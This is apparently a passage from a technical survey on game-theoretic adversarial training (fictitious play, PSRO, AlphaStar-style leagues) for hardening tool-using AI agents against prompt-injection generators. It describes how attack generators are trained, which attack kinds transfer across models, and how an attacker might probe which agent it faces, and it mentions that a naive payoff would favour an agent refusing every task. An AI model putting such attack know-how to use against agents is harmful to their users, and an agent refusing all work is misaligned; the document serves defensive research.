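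The pool might also help by giving the agent broader practice than any single generator could. Wang and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning among all the attacks written by the generators saved so far, and it rose throughout reinforcement learning. This measures the variety of the whole pool, so it could rise even if each generator settled on a narrow set of attacks, as long as different generators settled on different ones.

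### Dilution

Under a uniform draw, the newest generator's share of the training at iteration i is 1/i, which falls from 10% at iteration 10 to 5% at iteration 20. With 16 rollouts per task, about 44% of the groups at iteration 20 would contain no attack from the newest generator. Yet that generator is the most likely to exploit the agent's current weaknesses, because it was trained against the latest agent.

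Over a whole run the imbalance is larger still. The first generator takes part in every iteration and receives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

iterations' worth of rollouts by the end of iteration 20. The twentieth receives 0.05, or 72 times fewer. Hernandez and colleagues point out the same bias in self-play and worry that the learner spends too much time against early policies, which are often close to random. The initial imitation training in ARLAS reduces that problem.

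Recency weighting gives newer generators a larger share of the rollouts. Hernandez and colleagues tried weighting each opponent in proportion to 1/d², where d is 1 for the newest opponent, 2 for the one before it, and so on. A gentler rule would give half the rollouts to the newest generator and draw the other half uniformly from the whole pool. The table shows the shares with 20 saved generators.

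| Sampling rule | Newest generator | Tenth generator | Oldest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half newest, half uniform | 52.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Proportional to 1/d² | 63% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The inverse-square rule favours recent opponents so heavily that it is close to training against the latest one alone, which helps explain why it brought back cycles in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Heinrich and Silver found a milder version of the problem in poker. They ran exact fictitious play but gave each new best response a constant share of the average, so the weight on older responses shrank. Larger shares gave faster early progress, but exploitability levelled off at a higher value. Recency weighting may therefore suit short training runs better than long ones.

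Difficulty weighting ignores age and favours the generators that still beat the agent. In the invented cross-play table from the section on forgetting, Generators 1, 2 and 3 succeeded against the newest agent in 35%, 15% and 20% of attempts. Weights proportional to these rates would give them 50%, 21% and 29% of the next rollouts. Generator 1 is the oldest, so recency weighting would have given it the smallest share, even though the agent's defence against it had slipped.

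This requires up-to-date success rates. ARLAS trains on 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 2,048. If 20 generators shared these equally, each would get about 100, enough to estimate a 20% success rate with a standard error of four percentage points. But once a generator's weight falls close to zero, the software stops collecting results for it and could miss the return of an old weakness. Reserving a small part of training for generators drawn uniformly at random would prevent this.

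As with single scenarios, the agent learns nothing under GRPO from a generator that always wins. Developers could therefore weight generators by learnability and train the agent on demonstrations of play against those that always win.

Large game-playing systems have combined these rules. Hernandez and colleagues report that OpenAI's Dota 2 program played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions, chosen by how much it could still learn from them. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a prioritised form of fictitious self-play. The choice of rule remains largely untested for tool-using agents. Wang and colleagues compared a uniform draw only with training against the latest generator, and did not try weights based on recency, difficulty or an equilibrium computed from the cross-play table.

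## Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play weights past opponents by how often the other side has chosen them, so a generator whose attacks no longer work can keep a large share of the training. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead plays all the saved models against one another, treats the results as the payoff table of a small game, and trains against that game's equilibrium. It adapts double oracle, an exact method for games with finitely many strategies, to trained policies.

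### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle to plan a robot's route through a building where an opponent has placed hidden sensors. The robot has too many possible paths to list in a payoff table, but an ordinary route planner can quickly find the best path against any given mixture of sensor positions. A procedure that returns a best response is called an oracle, and double oracle needs one for each player.

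Each player starts with a single arbitrary strategy. Every round then has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies in their populations.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, this time from among all possible strategies.
3. Add the new responses to the populations.

In a zero-sum game, the first step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Let Mᵢⱼ be the attack success rate of generator j against agent i. The agent's side chooses a probability xᵢ for each saved agent, and a ceiling v, to

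minimize v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≤ v for every generator j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Each constraint keeps one generator's success rate at or below v, so the solution is the policy mixture that minimizes the highest success rate of any generator. A corresponding program with the roles reversed gives the generator's mixture.

The best responses also provide a stopping test. If the best attack on the agent's mixture succeeds 35% of the time, the value of the full game can't be above 35%. If the best defence against the generator's mixture still lets 20% of attacks through, the value can't be below 20%. When the two bounds meet, both mixtures are equilibrium strategies. In practice, McMahan and colleagues stop once the bounds are close enough.

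The small example with two attacks takes four rounds, starting from policy a and attack A.

| Round | Agent's mixture | Generator's mixture | Value of restricted game | Bounds on the full game | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | A | 10% | 10% to 60% | B |
| 2 | a | B | 60% | 10% to 60% | b |
| 3 | half a, half b | half A, half B | 35% | 20% to 35% | c |
| 4 | c | half A, half B | 20% | 20% to 20% | nothing |

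In round 3, the two constraints are 10x + 60(1 − x) ≤ v and 60x + 10(1 − x) ≤ v, where x is the probability of a. The smallest possible v is 35, at x = 0.5. Policy c lets through only 20% of an even mixture of attacks, so it joins the population and receives all the probability. Fictitious play also finds c but keeps returning to a and b, whereas double oracle stops.

Double oracle always ends at an equilibrium. It must stop because every round except the last adds at least one strategy, and there are finitely many to add. When it stops, neither player has a new best response, so neither can gain by playing a strategy outside the restricted game. The restricted game's equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

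The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. In rock-paper-scissors, the populations have to include all three moves. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games with long sequences of moves.

Double oracle needed far fewer rounds in McMahan and colleagues' tests. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it finished in 30 rounds, which took 18 seconds. Solving the whole game as a single linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer was running out of memory. On a smaller map with 328 placements, double oracle finished in 47 rounds, so it never had to consider most of the placements.

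### Replacing strategies with trained models

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned double oracle into PSRO. They replaced the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the exact payoffs with averages over simulated games.

For a generator and an agent, a round of PSRO would start by using the cross-play table to compute a meta-strategy for each side, which is a probability distribution over that side's saved models. The software then trains a new agent, drawing a frozen generator from the generators' meta-strategy for each rollout, and trains a new generator against the agents' meta-strategy in the same way. Both new models join their populations, and the software runs the matchups missing from the table. The opponents and their probabilities stay fixed during training, so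 neither new model has to adapt to an opponent that is still learning.

PSRO leaves the choice of meta-strategy open, and several familiar methods are special cases.

| Opponents that get the weight | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the latest saved opponent | Taking turns against a frozen opponent, which cycles in the small example |
| Only the opponent still in training | Self-play in which both sides learn at once |
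| All saved opponents equally | Fictitious play |
| Those in the equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

A drawback of equilibrium weights is that many saved opponents get no weight. In round 2 of the example, the generator's mixture is all B, so the new agent trains only against B. It learns policy b, which lets through 60% of type A attacks. The cross-play table shows this weakness and the next round corrects it, but a large model might need many corrections.

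Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum probability of γ/n, where n is the number of policies in the mixture. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, for example, each policy has at least a 4% chance of being chosen. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, exploitability was lowest with γ = 0.4, while γ = 0.1 worked best for winning against fixed opponents.

They also compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) on Leduc hold'em. PSRO improved faster at first, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. The researchers suggest that NFSP's imitation network learns a more accurate average strategy late in a hand, while PSRO only mixes complete policies. PSRO did better against fixed opponents, perhaps because its policies had trained to exploit other policies' flaws.

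Each cell in the table needs a score that also counts task completion, as the rewards in *CoER* do. Otherwise, the linear program would give all the weight to an agent that refused every task. The linear program also assumes a zero-sum game. In other games, equilibria are much harder to compute and there may be several, so the asymmetric rewards in *GPT-Red* would require a different solver.

### The cost and noise of the table

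With ten generators, ten agents and 200 rollouts for each pair, filling the payoff table takes 20,000 rollouts. Adding one model to each side creates 21 new pairs, which take 4,200 more rollouts. With 20 models on each side, the same addition takes 8,200.

For comparison, ARLAS uses 2,048 rollouts in each training iteration. If a new model needed 20 iterations, training one for each side would take about 82,000 rollouts, and updating the table would add little to that until the populations were very large. The slowest step varies by application. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies game simulation as the main computational bottleneck, whereas the robot's route planner took at least 90% of the running time in McMahan's tests.

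Developers can also avoid filling in the whole table. During training, they use it only to determine the mixture of opponents, and they can compute some mixtures, such as a uniform one, without it. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) uses this idea to reduce simulation in two-player zero-sum games.

The linear program magnifies the sampling error in the table because it favours models with lucky results. Suppose ten saved agents all let through 20% of one generator's attacks. After 200 rollouts each, the lowest of the ten estimates would be about 16% on average, and the program would choose that agent and report the lower figure instead of the true 20%. Developers can correct the reported value by testing the chosen mixture on fresh rollouts.

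The weights can also change abruptly. In the comparison of self-play methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors, Hernandez and colleagues computed an equilibrium over 100 checkpoints from a PSRO run, and the 34th had the largest weight. When they left out the last eight checkpoints, the weight of the 92nd rose from about 1% to about 3%, which made it the largest. A checkpoint's weight therefore depends heavily on which others are in the population, and a low weight doesn't mean the checkpoint is weak.

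### When training misses the best response

PSRO's stopping test can end the loop too early if training misses a better policy. Suppose reinforcement learning fails to discover policy c in round 3 of the example because the agent never tries asking the user. The new agent would do no better than 35%, the bounds would appear to meet, and the loop would stop with a mixture of a and b. Bighashdel and colleagues call the result of such a search a resource-bounded equilibrium, meaning that the search found no improvement with the computation available.

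According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO converges even with imperfect best responses, as long as it keeps adding new policies for each player. But this guarantee relies on the policies eventually covering the whole game if necessary, which is impossible for language models. With only 10 or 20 rounds, a training method that finds strong responses matters much more.

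A search is most likely to fail when the opponents are strong. A new generator that faces a robust mixture of agents may never succeed without a head start, such as the initial imitation training in ARLAS. Developers could also run each search from several starting points and stop only if every run fails.

### Exploitability that rises before it falls

Stopping PSRO early may leave a developer with a more exploitable policy than the starting one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies per player. When both players have only strategy 1, each could gain 1 by switching to strategy 2, so the total exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds strategy 2 to both populations, and the restricted equilibrium puts all the weight on it. But strategy 3, which neither population contains yet, beats strategy 2 by 2 points, so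 the total exploitability rises to 4.

The error comes from choosing a mixture that is safe only against the opponents already in the table. Anytime double oracle instead restricts one player at a time and allows the opponent any strategy in the full game. In the example, this makes the best mixture two-thirds strategy 1 and one-third strategy 2, with a total exploitability of 4/3. The exploitability of this exact version can't increase between rounds, because every earlier mixture remains available as the population grows.

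Large games have too many possible opponents to solve this problem exactly, so McAleer and colleagues approximate it. For agents and generators, this means training a new generator against a mixture of saved agents while the mixture shifts toward the agents that do best against it. The generator then joins the population. This version no longer guarantees steady improvement, but it was far less exploitable than ordinary PSRO on Leduc hold'em and small random games.

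*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the method. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, it adds two policies per round, one trained against the least exploitable mixture and the other against the opponent's latest policy, and this improved performance.

Developers who only deploy at the end may not need the anytime method. They could take the simpler approach of running ordinary PSRO, then training new generators against the final population and using them to choose the mixture to deploy. As Bighashdel and colleagues explain, the least exploitable mixture in a growing population never gets worse, whichever rule chose the training opponents. To have an advantage in training, the anytime method must therefore produce better policies, and its guarantee alone doesn't show that it does.

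### Training several models at once

Ordinary PSRO has to finish each best response before it starts the next. Lanctot and colleagues sped this up with deep cognitive hierarchies, in which a fixed number of levels train at the same time and each level trains against a mixture of the policies below it. Developers have to choose the number of levels in advance, and the upper levels train against opponents that keep changing.

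*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) solved both problems by freezing levels one at a time. Several policies train in parallel, but the lowest one faces only frozen opponents. When it stops improving, it joins the frozen population, the next policy up becomes the lowest, and a new policy starts at the top. The new lowest policy has a head start because it has already been training. Since every policy finishes its training against frozen opponents, the method keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee. It beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces.

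Starting each new model from the previous one's weights would give it a head start with less compute, but the nine-round Go experiment suggests that this can limit a generator to one kind of attack.

### Choosing for diversity

PSRO wastes a round if the new model behaves much like an old one, so some variants reward diversity. Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or ties with, so that each one develops its own strengths. *Pipeline PSRO* shows that this rule can stop the search too early in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.4.

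The method starts with rock and adds paper, then scissors. The equilibrium over these three moves gives each a weight of one third. The method then trains a response for rock against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth move earns only 0.4, so rock remains the best response. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the method stops without finding the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO trains against all three moves together. Each of the three earns 0 against that mixture and the fourth earns 0.4, so PSRO adds the fourth move and reaches the equilibrium of the full game.

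Other variants measure diversity directly. Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish behavioural diversity, which compares the situations policies reach and the actions they take, from response diversity, which compares their results against the same opponents. A generator that uses unusual wording might score well on behavioural diversity even if its attacks work on the same agents as those of earlier generators.

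In the small example, attack A succeeds against saved policies a, b and c in 10%, 60% and 20% of attempts, and attack B in 60%, 10% and 20%. A new generator with rates of 35%, 35% and 20% adds nothing to the game and leaves the equilibrium unchanged, since an even mixture of A and B gives the same results. One with rates of 30%, 30% and 40% would change the equilibrium. It is weaker than the even mixture against a and b, but it succeeds against c twice as often as any mixture of A and B.

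Bighashdel and colleagues report a 2023 finding that earlier diversity measures, including response diversity, had no clear connection to how close a population was to equilibrium. The 2023 paper proposed enlarging the set of behaviours that mixtures of the population can produce. Enlarging this set can lower the exploitability of the best mixture but never raises it.

### Deploying a mixture

PSRO returns a population of agents and a probability for each, so the most faithful way to deploy the result is to draw one agent at random for each rollout. The agents can take little storage, as in ARLAS. However, users would notice that the same request was handled differently on different days, and developers would have to test and maintain every agent with a positive probability.

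The guarantee also assumes that attackers don't know which agent they face. In the small example, an even mixture of a and b lets through 35% of attacks, but an attacker who could identify the active agent, perhaps by first sending a harmless email, would succeed 60% of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues tested whether the mixture was necessary in a first-person game of laser tag. They trained several pairs of players that differed only in their random starting point, then matched players from different pairs. The table shows how much of their combined reward players lost with partners from other pairs. The last two columns are for a ten-level deep cognitive hierarchy.

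| Map | Players trained only with each other | Mixture of all levels | Highest level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

The mixture coped with unfamiliar players much better than the highest level alone did on two maps, and slightly worse on the third. Training against a population accounted for most of the benefit in every case. This test measured how well players adapted to others, not how they fared against an opponent trained to exploit them.

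Developers who want a single model can distil the mixture by training one agent to imitate complete rollouts from all its members, much as neural fictitious self-play does. The distilled model may make mistakes that no member made, so developers need to test it separately against newly trained generators. They can also avoid separate models from the start. Bighashdel and colleagues describe NeuPL, which represents every policy in the population with one shared network, so skills learned for one policy carry over to the next.

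The problem sometimes disappears, as in the small example, where the final mixture gives all its weight to policy c because c is good enough against both attacks. If language models can usually learn several defences at once, as Paulus and colleagues assume in their ideal case, PSRO's final equilibrium may consist mostly of one agent, though the population would still have been useful for finding that agent.

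### PSRO with language models

An early application to language models used chat models without tools. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, treated the search for harmful answers as a game between attacking and defending models, and Bighashdel and colleagues list the work among PSRO's applications. Ma's team tested attackers from the fifth and twelfth iterations on several open models. These attackers outperformed human-written prompts and attackers trained by other methods. One baseline had trained against a fixed defender, but it also lacked the evolutionary search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the game's contribution.

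More recent systems use a language model as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of how they play. People can read the code to inspect each policy's strategy. Hennes and colleagues credit LLM-PSRO, a 2025 system, with introducing the idea.

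After 20 training rounds on repeated rock-paper-scissors, the final mixture of policies played 43 programs from past competitions. Scores are wins minus losses over 1,000 throws.

| How the method produced its policies | Average score | Score against the most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search over programs | +51 | −25 |
| Repeated rewriting, with opponents' code in the prompt | +160 | −38 |
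| One attempt, with no information about opponents | +135 | −614 |
| Reinforcement learning, as in ordinary PSRO | −109 | −423 |

The programs written without information about opponents had a good average score but lost very badly to at least one opponent, which the average alone would have hidden. Even the worst score among 43 programs is only a lower bound on exploitability.

Prompts that always included the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium mixture generally worked better than prompts that included only opponents above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the prompt included only that opponent and the language model wrote a program that beat it but was brittle against others. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it matches the overfitting that led Lanctot's team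 to set a minimum probability.

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a contest between a scenario generator and an agent. A language model writes programs that solve packing and routing problems, and programs that generate difficult problems for those solvers. The payoff is the percentage by which a solution falls short of a reference solution. Like regret, this payoff gives the generator little reward for problems that are hard for every solver.

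In each of eight rounds, the software evaluates every solver on every generator, computes an equilibrium and writes a new program for each side. In one packing run, the equilibrium put most of the generators' weight on a program whose items seemed easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps later. The next solver chose placements that fit somewhat less tightly at first but kept more useful space.

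Ke and colleagues compared their method with the same program search trained on a fixed distribution of problems. On route-planning problems with 501 to 1,000 cities, their method's routes were on average 1.4% longer than the best known, compared with 3.4% for the fixed distribution. On a difficult packing test where items arrived from smallest to largest, the shortfall was 12% instead of 40%. Their method also did better when both had the same running time.

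Another ablation removed the populations, so each new program trained only against the opponent's latest one. This did better than the fixed distribution but worse than the full method, especially on large and structured route-planning problems. The result is evidence that keeping old opponents helps when language models write the strategies. But the ablation also removed the equilibrium weights, so drawing uniformly from the same populations might have done as well as the full method.

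These problems suit PSRO better than agent safety does, because short programs take little compute to run and their results can be scored numerically without a judge. However, Ke and colleagues warn that some reference solutions are only approximate, which adds noise to the payoff table. Using a language model to judge an agent's rollouts would also add noise.

None of the language-model systems described here runs full PSRO on tool-using agents. ARLAS has several of the parts, including saved generators, saved agents and cross-play tables, but it samples its generators uniformly and trains each new generator only against the latest agent. PSRO can run on top of existing reinforcement learning software, so the main obstacle is probably the amount of training that good responses require. A useful first experiment would be to sample ARLAS's generators by equilibrium weights, with a minimum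 probability for each, and compare the result with uniform sampling at the same number of rollouts.

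## Leagues and mixed populations of opponents

PSRO trains every new model for the same purpose, to find the best response to a mixture of saved opponents. The pool of past generators in ARLAS has even less specialization, since its members are all snapshots of one learner. A league trains several models at the same time with different objectives. Some are trained to do well against everyone, and others only to find weaknesses in particular opponents. Models of the second kind can be useful even if they are easy to beat.

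### AlphaStar's three kinds of player

DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that StarCraft strategies often beat one another in cycles, so ordinary self-play may never make progress. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for 12 learners in all. Every learner started from a network trained to imitate human players. The software regularly added frozen copies of the learners to the league as permanent opponents, and by the end there were almost 900.

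The main agents were the players DeepMind wanted to end up with. Their training games were 35% self-play, 50% against past players of every kind, and 15% against past main exploiters and against older main agents that they could no longer beat.

Main exploiters trained only against main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the software saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. Resetting makes an exploiter less likely to keep refining one trick, as the adversaries did in the nine-round Go experiment. To give new exploiters something to learn from, the software also matched them with earlier versions of the main agents, particularly when the exploiters were winning less than 20% of games against the current versions.

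League exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could handle. After saving a copy of a league exploiter, the software reset it with a probability of 25%. Main exploiters did not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter could rely on a strong but fragile strategy.

### Prioritised sampling

Games against opponents that a learner always beats are mostly wasted. AlphaStar therefore chose a past opponent B with probability

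P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where x_B is the learner's chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The usual choice of f was (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that still win, and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest ones. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the software used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near the learner's own level. This is the learnability score from the section on choosing scenarios, applied to opponents.

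In an invented example, an agent resists 95%, 70%, 50% and 5% of the attacks from four saved generators. The table shows what share of the agent's training would be against each generator.

| Agent's success rate | Uniform | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 3% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 70% | 25% | 17% | 7% | 38% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 20% | 45% |
| 5% | 25% | 53% | 72% | 9% |

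Under the squared rule, most of the training is against a generator that almost always wins, which works poorly with GRPO. If every scenario from a given generator is equally hard, only about 51% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures, compared with 86% under x(1 − x). But under x(1 − x), just 9% of the training is against the most dangerous generator.

### What each part of the league contributed

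Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The table gives the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from game results. It also gives relative population performance, the expected result when two populations each play their equilibrium mixture.

| Members of the league | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
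|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped. The Elo test may favour the full league somewhat, because 40 of the test opponents came from an earlier stage of full league training.

Another experiment used only main agents and varied their opponents. The researchers measured forgetting as each learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

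| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions with prioritised sampling | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against past opponents protected the learner against forgetting, but training only against them made it much weaker, because most of its strength came from playing the current opponent. Prioritised sampling improved the rating by 130 points over uniform sampling but made almost no difference to forgetting. These results support training an agent against a mix of the newest generator and older ones, even if the developers do not build a full league.

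After 44 days of training, the full league's main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which suggests the main agents were getting harder to exploit. However, AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so its opponents could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the ratings do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

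### The same jobs for generators and agents

All AlphaStar learners play the same game, but a generator and an agent have different tasks. If the aim is a safer agent, generators therefore take on the exploiters' roles. The table separates what developers have tried from what is still only proposed.

| AlphaStar role | Counterpart | Tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The agent meant for release | *CoER* trains it against current and past generators | A reserved share of training for generators that have started winning again |
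| Main exploiter | A generator that attacks only the newest agent | ARLAS trains its generator this way | Regular resets during the loop |
| League exploiter | A generator that looks for attacks that work on every saved agent | GPT-Red trained against a range of agents | Several such generators, with resets |

A league could also contain exploiters on the agent's side. Developers would train an agent that they would never release to resist the attack that one generator uses most, even if this weakened the agent's other defences. They would do this so that the generator would have to learn a different attack.

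A generator that resets must relearn skills it already had. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a study of prompt injection, shows how valuable those skills can be. It took a generator trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and continued its training against another model, Muse-Spark-1.2. The generator's attack success rate against the new target rose from 14.2% to 61.9% on one measure and from 35.5% to 82.3% on another, and the improvement carried over to a newer version of the target. These figures don't measure variety, so the generator may have kept to the same kinds of attack. A league could keep one generator that continues from target to target and another that resets to a checkpoint saved after its initial training.

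### Earlier tests of simple populations

Researchers have tested populations without specialised roles on simulated robots and small games. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot can learn to lean north all the time, which makes it unstable when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, it has to prepare for wind from either side.

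They trained each robot controller against zero, one, three or five adversaries, picking one at random for each rollout. The adversaries started from different random weights, and nothing in their rewards encouraged them to differ. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs when the researchers changed the friction of different body parts.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
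|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Running | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Four-legged | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against the best population of adversaries raised the reward by 75% for the hopping robot, 13% for the running robot and only 2% for the four-legged one, compared with training against a single adversary. When tested against adversaries from other training runs, controllers trained against one adversary did very badly, while those trained against three mostly coped.

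The hopping robot did best with three adversaries, and its results roughly declined as the population grew to 11, where the computers ran out of memory. Total simulation was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less training. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline but did not test it separately.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, removed this limitation by training every opponent for as long as the main player. Training with n opponents therefore takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play. They measured exploitability by training new adversaries against the frozen player and counting the training steps they needed to beat it.

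In Laser Tag, a game in which two players try to hit each other with light beams, a new adversary needed almost twice as many training steps to beat a player trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. Training against the 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play, and adversaries that trained for longer still won on average. In Simple Push, where one player has to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for, training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against 16.

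Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many high-level strategies a game has than on the size of its environment. If so, a few generators might be enough for an agent, provided they use different strategies. In Simple Push, self-play players were exploitable only after the researchers added a channel for sending symbols that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the symbols, but an adversary could use them to confuse a real player, which loosely resembles prompt injection.

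### Many agents for one generator

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a population of agents, because generators that faced a single agent had often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that with many agents, especially ones very robust to different types of attack, the generator learned to look for each agent's particular weaknesses.

The small example shows why this can work. If a generator faces agents a and b equally often, it succeeds 35% of the time when it can't tell them apart and 60% when it can. To reach 60%, it has to use attack B against a and attack A against b, whereas one attack is enough against a single agent. GPT-Red can identify agents in practice because it tests draft attacks on the agent before submitting one.

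Training against a population of agents does not force a generator to vary its attacks if one attack works on every agent. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks imitating an agent's own reasoning worked reliably against a wide range of models, so a generator could use them against most of a population. Robust agents with different defences are therefore more useful than many similar ones.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen agents, then replayed the attacks that succeeded against each agent on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that GPT-Red had found strategies specific to each agent.

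This is only moderate evidence for several reasons:

- The test has no generator trained against a single agent for comparison.
- Some agents are more robust than others. An attack that works on a weak agent and fails on a strong one need not be tailored to the weak one. Better evidence would be pairs of agents where each resists the attacks that beat the other.
- The researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded. Some of those would fail on a second attempt even against the same agent.
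- Different attacks on different agents do not imply varied attacks on any one of them, and the agent in training needs that variety.

A generator trained against one agent can also find attacks that transfer. Wang and colleagues trained the *AgentSafeEvo* generator against a single opponent, and it still improved against GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a relatively strong opponent produced more effective and transferable attacks on unseen models, so they trained their standalone generators against GPT-4.1. Developers who can train against only one opponent should probably choose a strong one.

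### Which side needs the population

Training an agent against several generators mainly helps when the agent has learned the patterns of only one. Using several agents mainly helps when the generator depends on one agent's weaknesses, but this improves the agent's training only if the resulting attacks are more varied or effective. Since that isn't guaranteed, a developer whose agent fails against unfamiliar attacks should first try adding different generators.

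Training with several agents can take less computation than training with several generators, because the developer may already have older models to use as frozen opponents, which need to be run but not updated. New generators have to be trained. If four generators split the 2,048 rollouts in an ARLAS iteration equally, each would get 512, and giving each the full number would quadruple the total. Karthikeyan and Pant warn that limited training for each best response can leave a population full of under-trained policies.

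The memory needed for a population of models depends on how much the models share. The generators in ARLAS take little space, whereas nine different production models each need to be loaded separately, whether or not they are still being trained.

The amount of evaluation grows with the number of pairs of players, as in PSRO, but in a league the results also go out of date as the learners change. By the end of AlphaStar's training, DeepMind was tracking nearly 10,800 win rates, one for each pairing of 12 learners with almost 900 saved players, and it ran extra games to keep its estimates current. The whole league used 384 of Google's specialised AI processors.

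### Making the members differ

Vinitsky and colleagues needed only different random starting points to make their adversaries differ, but scenario generators usually start from the same pretrained language model and may already tend toward the same attacks. Random variation still has some effect, since the three runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* all lost diversity but ended with different mixtures of strategies.

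Developers can instead assign each member a strategy. AlphaStar's training similarly rewarded the main agents, in some games, for following a build order taken from a human game. In the smaller experiment, adding these human strategies raised the Elo rating from 1,400 to 1,540.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to attacks on chat models. Its grid has 14 categories of harm along one side and attack styles, such as role play or slang, along the other. Training rewards a generator for producing the requested combination, and a buffer organised by the same grid keeps good examples from across it. The method trains several specialised generators, and it covered 27.6% more of the grid than earlier methods. For tool-using agents, the grid could pair unsafe actions with strategies, so that one generator specialises in false authority and another in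 misleading tool descriptions. However, a fixed grid cannot reward strategies that its designers did not think of.

Topics are a weaker basis for specialisation than attack strategies. Two generators that write prompts about different crimes but use the same fictional framing would give a defending model little practice against new strategies. In the 2023 paper *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, the red-team models differed in both topic and attack strategy.

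*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards new strategies without a fixed list. A single generator attacks a frozen tool-using agent, and the software keeps a rolling dictionary of patterns from earlier attacks. An attack earns a bonus if those patterns do not already cover its strategy. The agent then trains on the successful attacks. This could produce as much variety as a population while using only one generator, as long as the dictionary captures strategies rather than wording. Generators in a league could share one dictionary, so that none earns a bonus for rediscovering another's attack.

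One can directly test whether two generators differ by training a separate copy of the agent against each, then measuring how well each copy resists the other generator. If the defence carries over fully in both directions, the second generator adds little, however different its attacks look. Otherwise, the agent needs practice against both, even when a person would call their attacks the same trick, as with the rings of stones in Go.

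## How trained agents fare against new attackers

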